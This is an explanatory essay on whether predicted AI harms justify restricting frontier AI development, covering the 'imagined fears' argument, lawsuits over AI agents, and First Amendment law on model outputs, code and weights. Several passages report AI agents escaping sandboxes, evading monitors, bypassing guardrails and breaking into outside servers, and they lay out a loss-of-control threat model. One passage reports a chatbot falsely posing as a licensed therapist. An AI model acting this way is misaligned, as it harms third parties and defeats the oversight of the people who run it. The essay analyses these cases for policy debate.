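# Can Plausible Future Harms Justify Restricting AI Development? The "Imagined Fears" Argument and Its Critics

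## What the "imagined fears" argument claims

The "imagined fears" argument is that predicted harms alone do not justify restricting a technology. Opponents of limits on artificial intelligence (AI) use it against new statutes and lawsuits, often citing earlier alarms over comic books, radio and video games. Critics respond that some harms are too large or permanent to wait for, and that the evidence on AI already goes beyond conjecture.

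Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which today come from a handful of companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the lasting loss of human control over AI. No such catastrophe has happened, and people who fear one are mainly worried about frontier AI.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction barring the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best systems, according to Nagle in *Just the Docs*. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general had already asked a judge in September to halt the development of new models at OpenAI alone. Both requests rely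 on break-ins committed earlier in the year by AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. A freeze on every more capable model would be out of proportion to a hacked website, but the nonprofits want to prevent harms up to "the deaths of literally every human being on the planet", as their complaint puts it, quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. Their suit raises the question of whether a judge or legislature may act on a harm of that sort before any of it has occurred.

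### The argument in four premises

The argument rarely appears whole. Its parts lie scattered over briefs, policy papers and legal commentary, and put together they run as follows:

1. People have predicted the harm; nobody has observed it.
2. Past predictions of this kind were mostly wrong.
3. Restriction has certain costs to speech, to knowledge and to technical progress.
4. So whoever wants to restrict the technology must first show real harm.

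Line 4 is strictly a conclusion, but anyone who cites it to reject a particular law is using it as a premise.

Barthold (2026) supports premise 2 in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. He likens the alarm over chatbots to earlier alarms, traced by the US Supreme Court, over dime novels, film, radio drama, comic books and video games, and he expects the chatbot alarm to look overblown too. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, says in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that part of its work is keeping speech rights from weakening over "fears about emerging technologies". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, makes the same form of argument about copyright, urging judges not to widen the law because of an "imagined flood" of AI-made works. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature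 AI Regulation* (2025) states the conclusion most plainly, arguing that policy should address "specific, demonstrable harms rather than speculative risks".

FIRE and EFF were concerned with speech and copyright, and Barthold gives hostile superhuman AI one footnote. None of these writers was responding to a call to stop frontier AI. Applying the argument to catastrophic risk is therefore a step that its best-known defenders have mostly not taken.

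The costs in premise 3 are of two sorts. Barthold fears a government that can dictate what language models tell the public and so shade what citizens learn about history or politics. The *National Law Review* article warns of harm to innovation and offers some evidence from another industry, citing a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo. They found that a surge in liability risk for polymer suppliers did large damage to innovation in medical implants, further down the supply chain. Still, "certain" is a strong word, since the same article lists the unintended consequences of early AI rules among the things that nobody yet knows. A ban is certain to stop the banned activity at once, but the loss of the inventions that would have followed is a prediction, and a consistent defender of premise 1 ought to treat it as one.

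The fourth line also doesn't follow from the first three without two more assumptions. The first is that wrongly restricting a harmless technology is about as bad as wrongly permitting a dangerous one. The second is that society can safely wait, because the first real instance of the harm will be small enough to survive and will leave time to respond. Nobody needed to defend the second assumption for comic books, but whether it holds for a permanent loss of control over AI is the point in dispute.

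Critics of the argument dispute different parts of it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* disputes Premise 1. The complaint is part of a suit against OpenAI over an attack that its agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It does not rely on catastrophic scenarios. It dismisses talk of rogue machines as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", the result of using a flawed environment to test models known to be dangerous.

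The nonprofits cite the July attack too, but they also reject premises 2 and 4. They answer the record of past media alarms with the record of dangerous products, arguing that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. They also cite David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official, who judged the risks much larger than those of a nuclear power station meltdown. On premise 4, their lawyer Matthew Platkin told Common Dreams that the court should step in before the harm occurs. A resident of Hawaii who had earlier sued OpenAI made the same argument in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He appealed to the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full proof is not in itself a reason to delay preventing serious harm.

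Some defenders of lighter rules dispute premise 3. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* covers a suit in which SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, calls such transparency the floor of AI governance. On his view, a duty to disclose is a small burden compared with a ban, so premise 3 does not weigh equally against every kind of rule.

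### From observed to conceivable harm

Premise 1 treats "predicted" and "observed" as if there were nothing in between. A scale with four steps fits the AI debate better.

Harm that has already been observed is the strongest ground for restricting AI development. One example is the attack on Hugging Face, which according to California lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Even when harm has occurred, people can dispute whether the technology caused it. After a teenager's suicide, his mother sued the chatbot company Character.ai. Barthold calls the death a tragedy but replies that when very many people use chatbots, some suicides will follow chatbot use by coincidence.

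The next category is harm shown in tests. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reports that Florida, in its September motion, alleged that OpenAI and its competitors were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their products bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes (sealed test environments) or tried to evade monitors. Some of these cases reached outside systems. A model that only tries to evade a monitor inside a test has injured nobody. The developer learns that the model can behave this way under those conditions, but not whether it would do so in ordinary use. The July attack suggests that behavior in a test can easily become harm outside it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be confined to OpenAI's research environment.

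Below that is harm inferred from a supported causal path. The nonprofits' account of how people might lose control of AI has roughly this shape:

- Developers cannot reliably make their models act as intended.
- Agents sometimes get out of the environments meant to hold them.
- A developer may fail to notice. OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days later.
- The companies are handing more of the research on new models to the models themselves.
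- A far more capable system escapes, and nobody can bring it back under control.

There is some kind of evidence for every item on this list except the last, which has not happened. A predicted harm like this, with evidence for some of the steps that would lead to it, is a plausible harm.

The lowest category is speculative harm, which is merely conceivable and has neither a past instance nor a well-supported causal path. An example is a superhuman AI that wishes people ill, with no account of how a machine would acquire the wish or the means to act on it. Barthold puts hostile superhuman AI in this category and compares it to the theoretical possibility that a film villain secretly takes over every major newspaper.

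The nonprofits would place much the same outcome one step higher. They disagree with Barthold less about the last event than about whether the earlier ones make it more likely, and a count of incidents cannot settle that by itself. Hundreds of escapes by systems that people then shut down might show that worse is coming, or that containment fails in ways developers can repair.

The scale also shows that premise 4 is ambiguous. If "real harm" means observed harm, the premise rules out any action on catastrophic risk until at least a small catastrophe has occurred. If "demonstrable" harm includes harm that can be shown in a laboratory, then test results count, and the argument allows much more regulation than its defenders usually have in mind.

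### False alarms, missed warnings and the burden of proof

A government that decides under uncertainty can restrict something harmless (a false alarm) or fail to restrict something harmful (a missed warning). Better evidence reduces both errors. When the evidence doesn't settle the question, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if neither side can prove its case.

A made-up example shows how much the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a hundred new technologies cause alarm, and ten of them are dangerous. By the time lawmakers must decide, the evidence has correctly settled half of the dangerous cases and half of the harmless ones, leaving fifty open, five dangerous and forty-five harmless. If those who want restrictions must prove danger, all fifty remain unrestricted, which results in five missed warnings and no false alarms. If developers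 must instead prove safety, the same evidence leads lawmakers to restrict all fifty, which results in forty-five false alarms and no missed warnings.

Premise 2 amounts to the claim that harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones. If we only count errors, this supports placing the burden where premise 4 does, because five mistakes are fewer than forty-five. But the count ignores how serious each mistake is, so a missed warning about a lurid novel would count the same as a missed warning about an engineered pathogen.

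Each side also says that the other's error would be irreversible. Platkin speaks of "devastating and irreversible harm". *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* replies in effect that a law, once passed, is very hard to amend or remove, because special interests and the reputations of legislators protect it. *Nico Perrino on the most important free speech fight*, from Eternally Radical Idea, a newsletter close to FIRE, adds that governments rarely give up new powers voluntarily. This has some force, but a later legislature can repeal a bad statute, however reluctantly, while nobody can reverse mass death. Opponents of restriction have a better point when they argue that the harm done by false alarms is hard to see. *National Law Review* asks readers to imagine that early fears about aviation had stifled the jet engine; few people in that world would have known what they were missing.

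Premise 4 places one burden on "whoever wants to restrict", but American law sets a different burden for each institution. A legislature may generally act on a prediction, but judges will demand more if its statute burdens speech. In the SpaceXAI case, California is asking for the lenient "rational basis" test, the trial court applied the more demanding intermediate scrutiny, and the company wants strict scrutiny, the hardest of the three for a state to pass. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it and must support its rules with reasons and a record that a court can review. A plaintiff who asks a court to halt something must show an injury of its own before it can argue about anyone else's. The nonprofits therefore claim that AI's dangers have forced them to divert resources from other work, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. In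 the Hawaii case, OpenAI argued that the regulation of AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, which would have prevented the judge from deciding the matter however strong the evidence was. Evidence that is enough to justify a statute may therefore be of no use to a plaintiff in a lawsuit.

### Three camps

People who oppose a halt on frontier AI, or who are merely impatient with talk of extinction, often sound alike but hold at least three different positions.

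Some call catastrophic risk imaginary. Barthold does so in a footnote, and *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* remarks that uncontrollable superintelligence makes a compelling story in fiction. This camp's argument depends almost entirely on premise 1, so new evidence could in principle change its members' minds. Both texts date from before July 2026, and it is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would change the views they express.

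Others accept, or grant for the sake of argument, that the risk is real but still oppose restriction, relying on premise 3. One of their reasons is foreign competition, which can be a concern regardless of how serious one thinks the danger is. The Trump administration has so far declined to pursue large-scale regulation for fear of falling behind China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Another reason is distrust of the state. In the same footnote where he calls the danger speculative, Barthold argues that if a powerful and malevolent AI did appear, a government that had centralized control over AI would be even more useful for it to seize. The newsletter close to FIRE likewise grants that worries about AI and social media are real but holds that the proposed cure is worse, although it is concerned with speech and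 does not discuss extinction. More proof of danger will do little to persuade these opponents, who would need to be shown that a particular restriction works and that foreign rivals will not simply carry on.

A third camp holds that present harms matter more than future ones. Its members can accept premise 1 as applied to extinction and still want strict rules, because the harms they care about have already happened. Much of Florida's case against OpenAI concerns alleged harms of this kind. When the state sued in June, it alleged that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. In a later motion, it asked that OpenAI stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and stop advertising it as safe. None of this depends on a forecast about superintelligence. People who care about present harms can also worry about catastrophe. Brooke Istook,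 who heads Heat Initiative, one of the four nonprofits in the November suit, cites chatbots that push children toward suicide and AI-made images of child sexual abuse as further reasons to stop companies from developing systems they may be unable to control.

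## Whether a limit on AI development is a limit on speech

American legislatures may regulate pesticides or trucks on almost any rational prediction of harm, so premise 4 of the "imagined fears" argument, that whoever wants a restriction must first show real harm, is not a general rule of American law. Restrictions on speech need a stronger justification, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech". Even under the milder of the two demanding tests for such restrictions, the government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", a Supreme Court phrase that Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) quote in *Intentionally Unintentional*. If a developer can show that a rule restricts speech, it therefore gets something close to premise 4 as constitutional law. Otherwise, it will have to put the argument to politicians.

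Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a large language model (LLM) is speech. Both work for organizations concerned with AI risk and want the government to be able to block dangerous models, but they advise lawmakers to assume a high level of First Amendment protection.

### Listeners and editors

Barthold bases the case for protection on two rights, the first of which is the reader's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee confirmed that he wanted it. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressee, so it did not matter whether the Chinese publisher had any. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court overturned a man's conviction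 for possessing obscene films in his own home. Barthold argues that if Americans may receive foreign propaganda and even obscenity, they must also have a right to receive information from an LLM. He admits that *Stanley* is partly about the privacy of the home.

Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer a possible government argument that people have a right only to whatever the models are still allowed to produce. In that case, a Los Angeles bookseller had been convicted of possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a seller who is liable for everything on his shelves will stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. On this view, rules that make a developer cautious also restrict its readers.

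In the panel discussion *AI Regulation and Free Speech* (Ohm, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh also relied on *Lamont*. He added that many readers of a model's output go on to speak themselves, since someone who asks a model to draft a Facebook post usually means to publish it. Alan Rozenshtein, another panelist, expected judges to favor the listener theory because it lets them avoid deciding whether a model thinks or speaks.

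The second right belongs to the developer, as an editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that a social media company engages in expression when it ranks, labels and removes other people's posts. Barthold thinks AI companies do the same when they choose the training data, set the objectives of later training and decide what the model should refuse to do. His best example is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed it.

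*Moody* is weaker support than it looks. Barthold notes that the passage on editing was not strictly necessary to the ruling, and the Court left open in a footnote the status of algorithms that merely give users what they seem to want. The editorial argument also depends on how much control the editor has, and part of the case for catastrophic risk is that developers cannot reliably make their models act as intended. The more this is true, the harder it is to describe a given output as the developer's message. A company that claims its model's outputs as its own expression will also find it harder to argue in a later lawsuit that a harmful output was unforeseeable.

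### Words without a speaker

In a short 2023 essay, Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggested that in many common cases a model's output will be its creators' speech. Peter Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the output is normally nobody's speech. He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the possible speakers one by one.

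Salib argues that developers are not the speakers of a model's output, because they build a system that can say almost anything, including much that they have never considered or would reject. They also do not write the rules it uses to answer. Training produces those rules, in a form too complex for people to interpret. Salib compares developers to parents, whose child's words are not their own expression. Users are not speaking either, since they ask a question to get something they did not already have in mind. The model might be a speaker in some philosophical sense, but it has no constitutional rights. The company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the company has no speech rights in the output.

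Salib thinks the First Amendment still limits what the government may do, because people have an interest in listening even to speakers who lack rights, and they use models as tools for their own writing. In his view it protects both activities less strictly, so courts should apply intermediate scrutiny or something milder. Volokh rejected the point about tools when Rozenshtein raised it on the panel. He said the main legal question is whether the government objects to the content, so it may ban bullhorns at night in a residential street but may not tax typewriters used for particular messages.

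Atkinson and colleagues go further than Salib. They argue that a language model predicts likely continuations of a text without intending to communicate anything, so its output is not speech and users have at most a weak right to receive it. They make an exception when a developer directs a model to produce a particular message, but an ordinary safety filter would not qualify. Their argument depends on a view of how models work that might not hold for future systems. Salib's argument would hold even if models had intentions, because it depends only on who has rights under the Constitution.

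Defenders of protection reply that the law has never required a human author. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, cites corporate, anonymous and fictional speech, as well as the video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), whose scenes depend partly on what the player does. But people created the speech in all of these examples. A game designer wrote the characters' lines, and an anonymous pamphlet has an author who prefers not to be named. People also wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*. So none of these cases shows whether a right to receive speech exists when nobody is speaking. Mark and Scher compare the problem to a tree falling in the forest, where the crash is not speech even if somebody hears it.

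Salib and Volokh agree that the First Amendment applies in some form, but they disagree about whether the listener's interest is enough to require strict scrutiny. The only well-known AI case on the subject ended before any court had to decide that question.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.ai, the company's two founders, and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that the chatbot had presented itself as a romantic partner and, falsely, as a licensed psychotherapist. She said that it never told her son to talk to a human being when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult.

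The defendants asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court described their First Amendment defense as based mainly on users' right to receive content, rather than the company's right to publish it. Judge Anne Conway wrote in her May 2025 ruling that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", as Reason quotes her. Courthouse News reported this as a statement that language models are not speech, but she only declined to decide the question in the company's favor before either side had gathered evidence. The defendants had mostly argued that a chatbot resembles books or games, and she also wanted to hear how it does.

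In the same order, Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, a report carried by AM 590 The Answer. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the product liability claims continue only where the defect lay in the app's design, not in the ideas or expressions within it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*

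Conway took her doubts about speech from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in *Moody* whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold objects that Barrett was only raising a question. He also cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade even though they had let in almost everyone and edited nobody's message. He adds that Jackson Pollock made art without knowing where all the paint would land.

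No higher court reviewed the order. The parties reported a settlement in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Both sides can cite *Garcia*, but one trial judge's refusal to rule early does not bind any other court.

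### Code, weights and chips

*Garcia* was about words that had reached a reader. Most proposals to limit frontier AI would intervene before that point, and the argument that a rule limits speech depends on what the rule restricts.

The case for protecting model outputs as speech is strong but unsettled when people read those outputs. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, treating it as an amplified form of that person's own speech, but they don't expect courts to grant the model rights as a separate speaker. A law that forbade models to criticize the police would probably fail on either of the grounds Barthold gives.

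The best precedents for First Amendment protection concern source code, the text that programmers write and read. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a researcher challenged export rules that required a license before he could publish an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It treated the license as a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it occurs. The decision has little formal authority today because the court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government then changed its rules. A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code does, and applied intermediate scrutiny because the export rules targeted the code's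 function.

Later courts have mostly followed *Junger* in considering what code does. In *Vartuli* (2000), for example, the Second Circuit upheld a requirement that people who sold trading-advice software register. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, which engineers write in readable languages, discuss with each other and learn in graduate courses. The case for protection may be weaker for a company's secret code than for an academic's published program. It is stronger for research papers than for any code, and an order classifying them would be a traditional prior restraint.

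Model weights are the numbers, sometimes trillions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably does not protect them. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and they read *Bernstein* as not extending protection to object code. Nobody discusses a model's weights one by one, and the weights instruct a machine rather than a person. The analogy is reasonable, but it relies on a decision that no longer stands. They also mention the likely reply that function and expression are impossible to separate in a language model, because its function is to produce expression. A developer who wants to publish weights openly could add that a ban deprives the public of everything the model would have written, the same argument as in *Smith*.

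No court has ruled on training runs, the computations that turn data into weights. Publishing a training method is speech, but carrying it out on thousands of chips looks more like building from a blueprint. Mark and Scher give the example of a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers, though the First Amendment does not cover its elevator shafts. Barthold would object that the choice of training data is editorial. That objection works well against a rule about which books a model may learn from, but less well against a limit on the size of the run, which applies whatever the data contain. Still, Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment does protect AI, an outright moratorium would come dangerously close to a classic prior restraint.

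Computing power has the weakest claim to protection as speech. Hardware is outside the First Amendment, according to Mark and Scher, and Barthold accepts that the state may regulate the energy use and cybersecurity of AI companies. But a limit on equipment can be an attack on speech. The Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the bulk use of paper and ink after a Minneapolis newspaper sued. A general limit on very large data centers would be very different from that tax, but a limit that applied only to companies whose chatbots had produced output the governor disliked would be similar.

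### When the text is a command

AI agents make it harder to separate speech from conduct because they act by producing text. When an agent breaks into a server, the model generates text and other software executes it. Mark and Scher concede that the line is difficult to draw when a person may read a system's output or a program may turn it into an action.

One way to separate speech from conduct is to ask whether the text goes to a person, who can reject an argument, or to a server, which carries out a valid command. This is roughly the difference between source code and object code in *Bernstein*. It also matches how the law treats human hackers, whose break-ins don't count as speech just because they typed the commands. On this test, California's complaint about the attack on Hugging Face concerns conduct, even if every step of the attack began as words from a language model.

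Barthold nearly concedes part of this. Discussing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he accepts that agents might one day act with so little human input that nobody's editorial rights are involved. He insists that he would still have a right to read their messages to each other. Even if he would, that right does not extend to having the agents enter other people's computers.

Some actions by AI agents are still a mix of speech and conduct. An agent may pose as a colleague and write to an employee asking for a password, and the harm depends on the employee believing the message. But speech law already has exceptions for some harmful words, and Volokh sees no reason why libel, for instance, should gain protection because a machine produced it.

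### Caplan's shortcut

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks most of these distinctions are unnecessary. In Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS*, he contrasts two lines of Supreme Court decisions. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court let the federal government regulate wheat that a farmer grew to feed his own animals, which left almost no limit on its power over the economy. In the other line, the Court has protected speech very strongly, and the government generally cannot punish advocacy unless it is likely to produce imminent lawless action. Caplan concludes that if AI output is speech, "almost all regulation of AI is ipso facto illegal", and the government would have no more power over AI companies than over the *New York Times*. He adds that even a convinced doomer must admit that the danger of existing models is not imminent. He nevertheless bets that the Court will side with the government.

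Caplan's comparison with the *Times* undermines his conclusion. A newspaper has to obey tax, labor and antitrust law, and its reporters may not break into an office to get a story. Barthold, who defends the speech claim at length, says that someone can hold his view and still support consumer, labor, privacy and environmental rules for AI companies. Caplan also claims that Volokh, Lemley and Henderson basically agree with him, but Volokh told the panel that the protection is not absolute.

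One reader of Caplan's post replied that most potential regulation is aimed at conduct, including training data, safety testing and privacy. That is right about privacy but doubtful about safety testing. Asked about mandatory safety audits, Volokh said that the worry behind them is almost always what a model will say. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom on a chatbot's advice is physically injured, but the injury comes from the information. Mark and Scher are uncertain about this distinction. They first describe a rule against bioweapon instructions as closer to a ban on conduct, and a few paragraphs later they accept that such instructions would still be speech. Salib argues that any effective safety law must limit outputs, but that outputs lack full protection. If he is right about the first point and wrong about the second, Caplan's claim is correct for rules that forbid a model to give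 dangerous answers, which are an important group.

But Volokh was speaking in 2024, about chatbots. An audit that tests whether an agent escapes from its sandbox or attacks another company's servers examines the agent's actions, not what anyone might learn from reading its output. The more the feared harm comes from systems' actions, the less Caplan's argument covers, and the nonprofits' account of how people might lose control of AI is almost entirely about those actions.

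The nonprofits' proposed freeze covers both building and deployment. The ban on building mainly affects training runs, and it applies regardless of what opinions the new model's output would have contained. The ban on deployment gives the companies a better speech argument, because it would prevent millions of readers from getting answers they could not get otherwise. The nonprofits could respond that existing chatbots would remain available, and that their objection is to the new systems' ability to act. That response would be much weaker if the new model only answered questions.

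## How much proof of harm free-speech law demands

When a limit on AI does restrict speech, the government has to justify it. On a strict reading of the "imagined fears" argument, the government would have to prove that somebody has already been hurt. The US Supreme Court has no such general rule. It has struck down laws because the evidence of harm was weak, but it has also upheld restrictions that rested on predictions. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law that could shut down a social media platform because of what the Chinese government might do with its users' data.

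### Brandeis on fear

The most famous warning against suppressing speech out of fear comes from *Whitney v. California*, in which the Supreme Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction. Whitney had attended a meeting in Oakland to organize a branch of the Communist Party, and California convicted her of joining a group that advocated crime and violence as a means of political change. According to the excerpts in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California (1927)*, the majority gave great weight to the legislature's view that such groups were dangerous, and would have struck down the law only if it was arbitrary or unreasonable.

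In a separate opinion, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that fear of serious injury could not by itself justify suppressing speech: "Men feared witches and burnt women." He asked for reasonable grounds to believe that the speech would lead to a serious evil and that the evil was imminent. A well-founded prediction could therefore be enough, without proof that harm had already happened.

Brandeis insisted on imminence because people can answer a bad argument if they have time before the danger arrives. In that case, he wrote, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". This reasoning makes sense for a pamphlet, which does harm only by persuading readers, but it is much weaker for an AI agent that breaks into a server, because debate can't stop the agent.

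He also thought that judges must check the danger for themselves. He treated a legislature's finding of danger as a presumption that the defendant could rebut, as the National Constitution Center excerpts show. But he voted to uphold Whitney's conviction because she had not asked the trial court to decide whether the danger was clear and present, and because other testimony pointed to a conspiracy to commit serious crimes.

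The Court overruled *Whitney* in 1969, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Ohio had fined a Ku Klux Klan leader $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison after a television camera filmed hooded figures, some with guns, around a burning cross at a rally. In his speech he had said only that revenge "might have to be taken", which a commentary on the case describes as too conditional to count as incitement. Under the Court's test, as given in the University of Baltimore's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a state may not punish people for advocating violence or lawbreaking unless they aim to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed.

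The Court had earlier used a looser standard, which would suit people who worry about AI catastrophe much better. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders by asking whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction. Under that test, a large enough disaster can justify suppressing speech even if it is unlikely. Justice William O. Douglas, in his separate opinion in *Brandenburg*, thought such cases showed the danger of that approach. He wrote that the threats had been "often loud but always puny" and that only nervous judges had made them look serious.

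Bryan Caplan's point about imminent danger comes from *Brandenburg*, whose test applies to people who advocate lawbreaking. A developer who trains a model is not urging anyone to do anything. For most AI rules that burden speech, judges would apply one of the two general tests, strict or intermediate scrutiny.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

The two tests are easiest to understand as the later steps in a series of questions, which judges take roughly in this order:

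1. Does the law restrict speech, or place a disproportionate burden on people who engage in it? If it does neither, a rational reason is normally enough.
2. Does the speech fall under a traditional exception, such as incitement or obscenity? If so, the government has much more freedom to restrict it.
3. Does the law target speech because of its content? It does if it singles out a topic or message, and also if a neutral wording conceals disagreement with what people say.
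4. If the law targets content, it must pass strict scrutiny. The government has to identify an actual problem, show a compelling interest in solving it, and restrict no more speech than the solution requires.
5. If the law is content-neutral, it must pass intermediate scrutiny. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. It does not have to find the least restrictive method.

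A legislature cannot avoid this sequence by creating a new exception for speech it considers too harmful. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court rejected the idea that lawmakers may ban a type of speech because they judge that its social costs outweigh its value. A state could not, for instance, declare chatbot output unprotected because it thought the harm exceeded the benefit. It would have to show that a particular law passed the appropriate test.

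### The violent video games case

*Brown* concerned a 2005 California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the packaging. The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", offended community standards and lacked serious value for minors. Sellers who broke the law risked a fine of up to $1,000. The games industry sued before the state could enforce it and won in every court. Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices voted against the law, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the opinion for five of them.

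California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It relied mainly on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. Scalia objected that nearly all of this research showed correlation, not causation. If aggressive children prefer violent games, aggression will be correlated with playing them even if the games change nobody's behavior.

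The effects were also very small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of television violence. He had also admitted that researchers found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons or looked at a picture of a gun.

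This testimony raised doubts about the law's purpose as well as the harm. California had not restricted cartoons, and it allowed a child to have the most violent game on the market if a parent, aunt or uncle agreed. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" and suspected that the state just disliked games. The law was also too broad as a way of helping parents, because some parents had no objection to the games. Those who did object could already use the industry's voluntary age ratings.

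California argued that a legislature faced with competing studies may predict a causal link. Scalia replied that the Court had allowed such predictions under intermediate scrutiny, for a content-neutral law. Under strict scrutiny, the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". For laws that target the content of speech, this comes close to premise 4 of the "imagined fears" argument. But Scalia conceded that violent games might be a problem and that he and his colleagues might not let their own children play them, and he did not find the fear imaginary. In his view, the Constitution forbids restricting speech to address some real problems, even serious ones.

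Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because it was too vague. He thought Scalia was far too sure that playing a video game resembles reading a book. Courts should not "jump to the conclusion that new technology is fundamentally the same" as something familiar, he wrote, and legislators may be better placed to judge its effects. He worried that Scalia's standard might require evidence that nobody could realistically obtain. He pointed out that the industry had adopted its ratings under the threat of federal regulation, which the ruling might now remove. Alito's warning is a good answer to people who dismiss concerns about AI by pointing to comic books, and it applies equally to people who assume that AI must resemble nuclear power.

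Justice Stephen Breyer would have upheld the law. He accepted strict scrutiny but wanted to apply it less mechanically, weighing the burden on speech against the law's benefits. He considered the burden modest, since any child could still get a game with a parent's help. As evidence of harm he cited studies that followed children over time, laboratory experiments and statements by associations of doctors and psychologists, and he listed research on both sides in two appendices. The experiments are a fair answer to the complaint about correlation, because the researchers randomly chose who would play a violent game. But they mostly measured behavior shortly afterwards, which is weak evidence about crime or lasting aggression.

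Breyer admitted that, like most judges, he lacked the expertise to say which experts were right, so he deferred to the legislature. Scalia treated the same uncertainty as a reason to strike the law down. They read some of the studies differently, but much of their disagreement was about which side should lose when experts cannot settle a question.

Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, calls Scalia's opinion in *Brown* a "formidable bulwark" for new communications technologies. The description is fair when lawmakers object to what a technology communicates, but *Brown* is less help when they object to what the technology does, because its burden of proof applies to laws that target content.

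### When a prediction was enough

California had relied on *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television. Congress had required cable operators to carry local broadcast stations because it feared that many stations would otherwise lose their audiences and fail. The cable companies objected that the rule reduced their control over their own channels. The Court treated the rule as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

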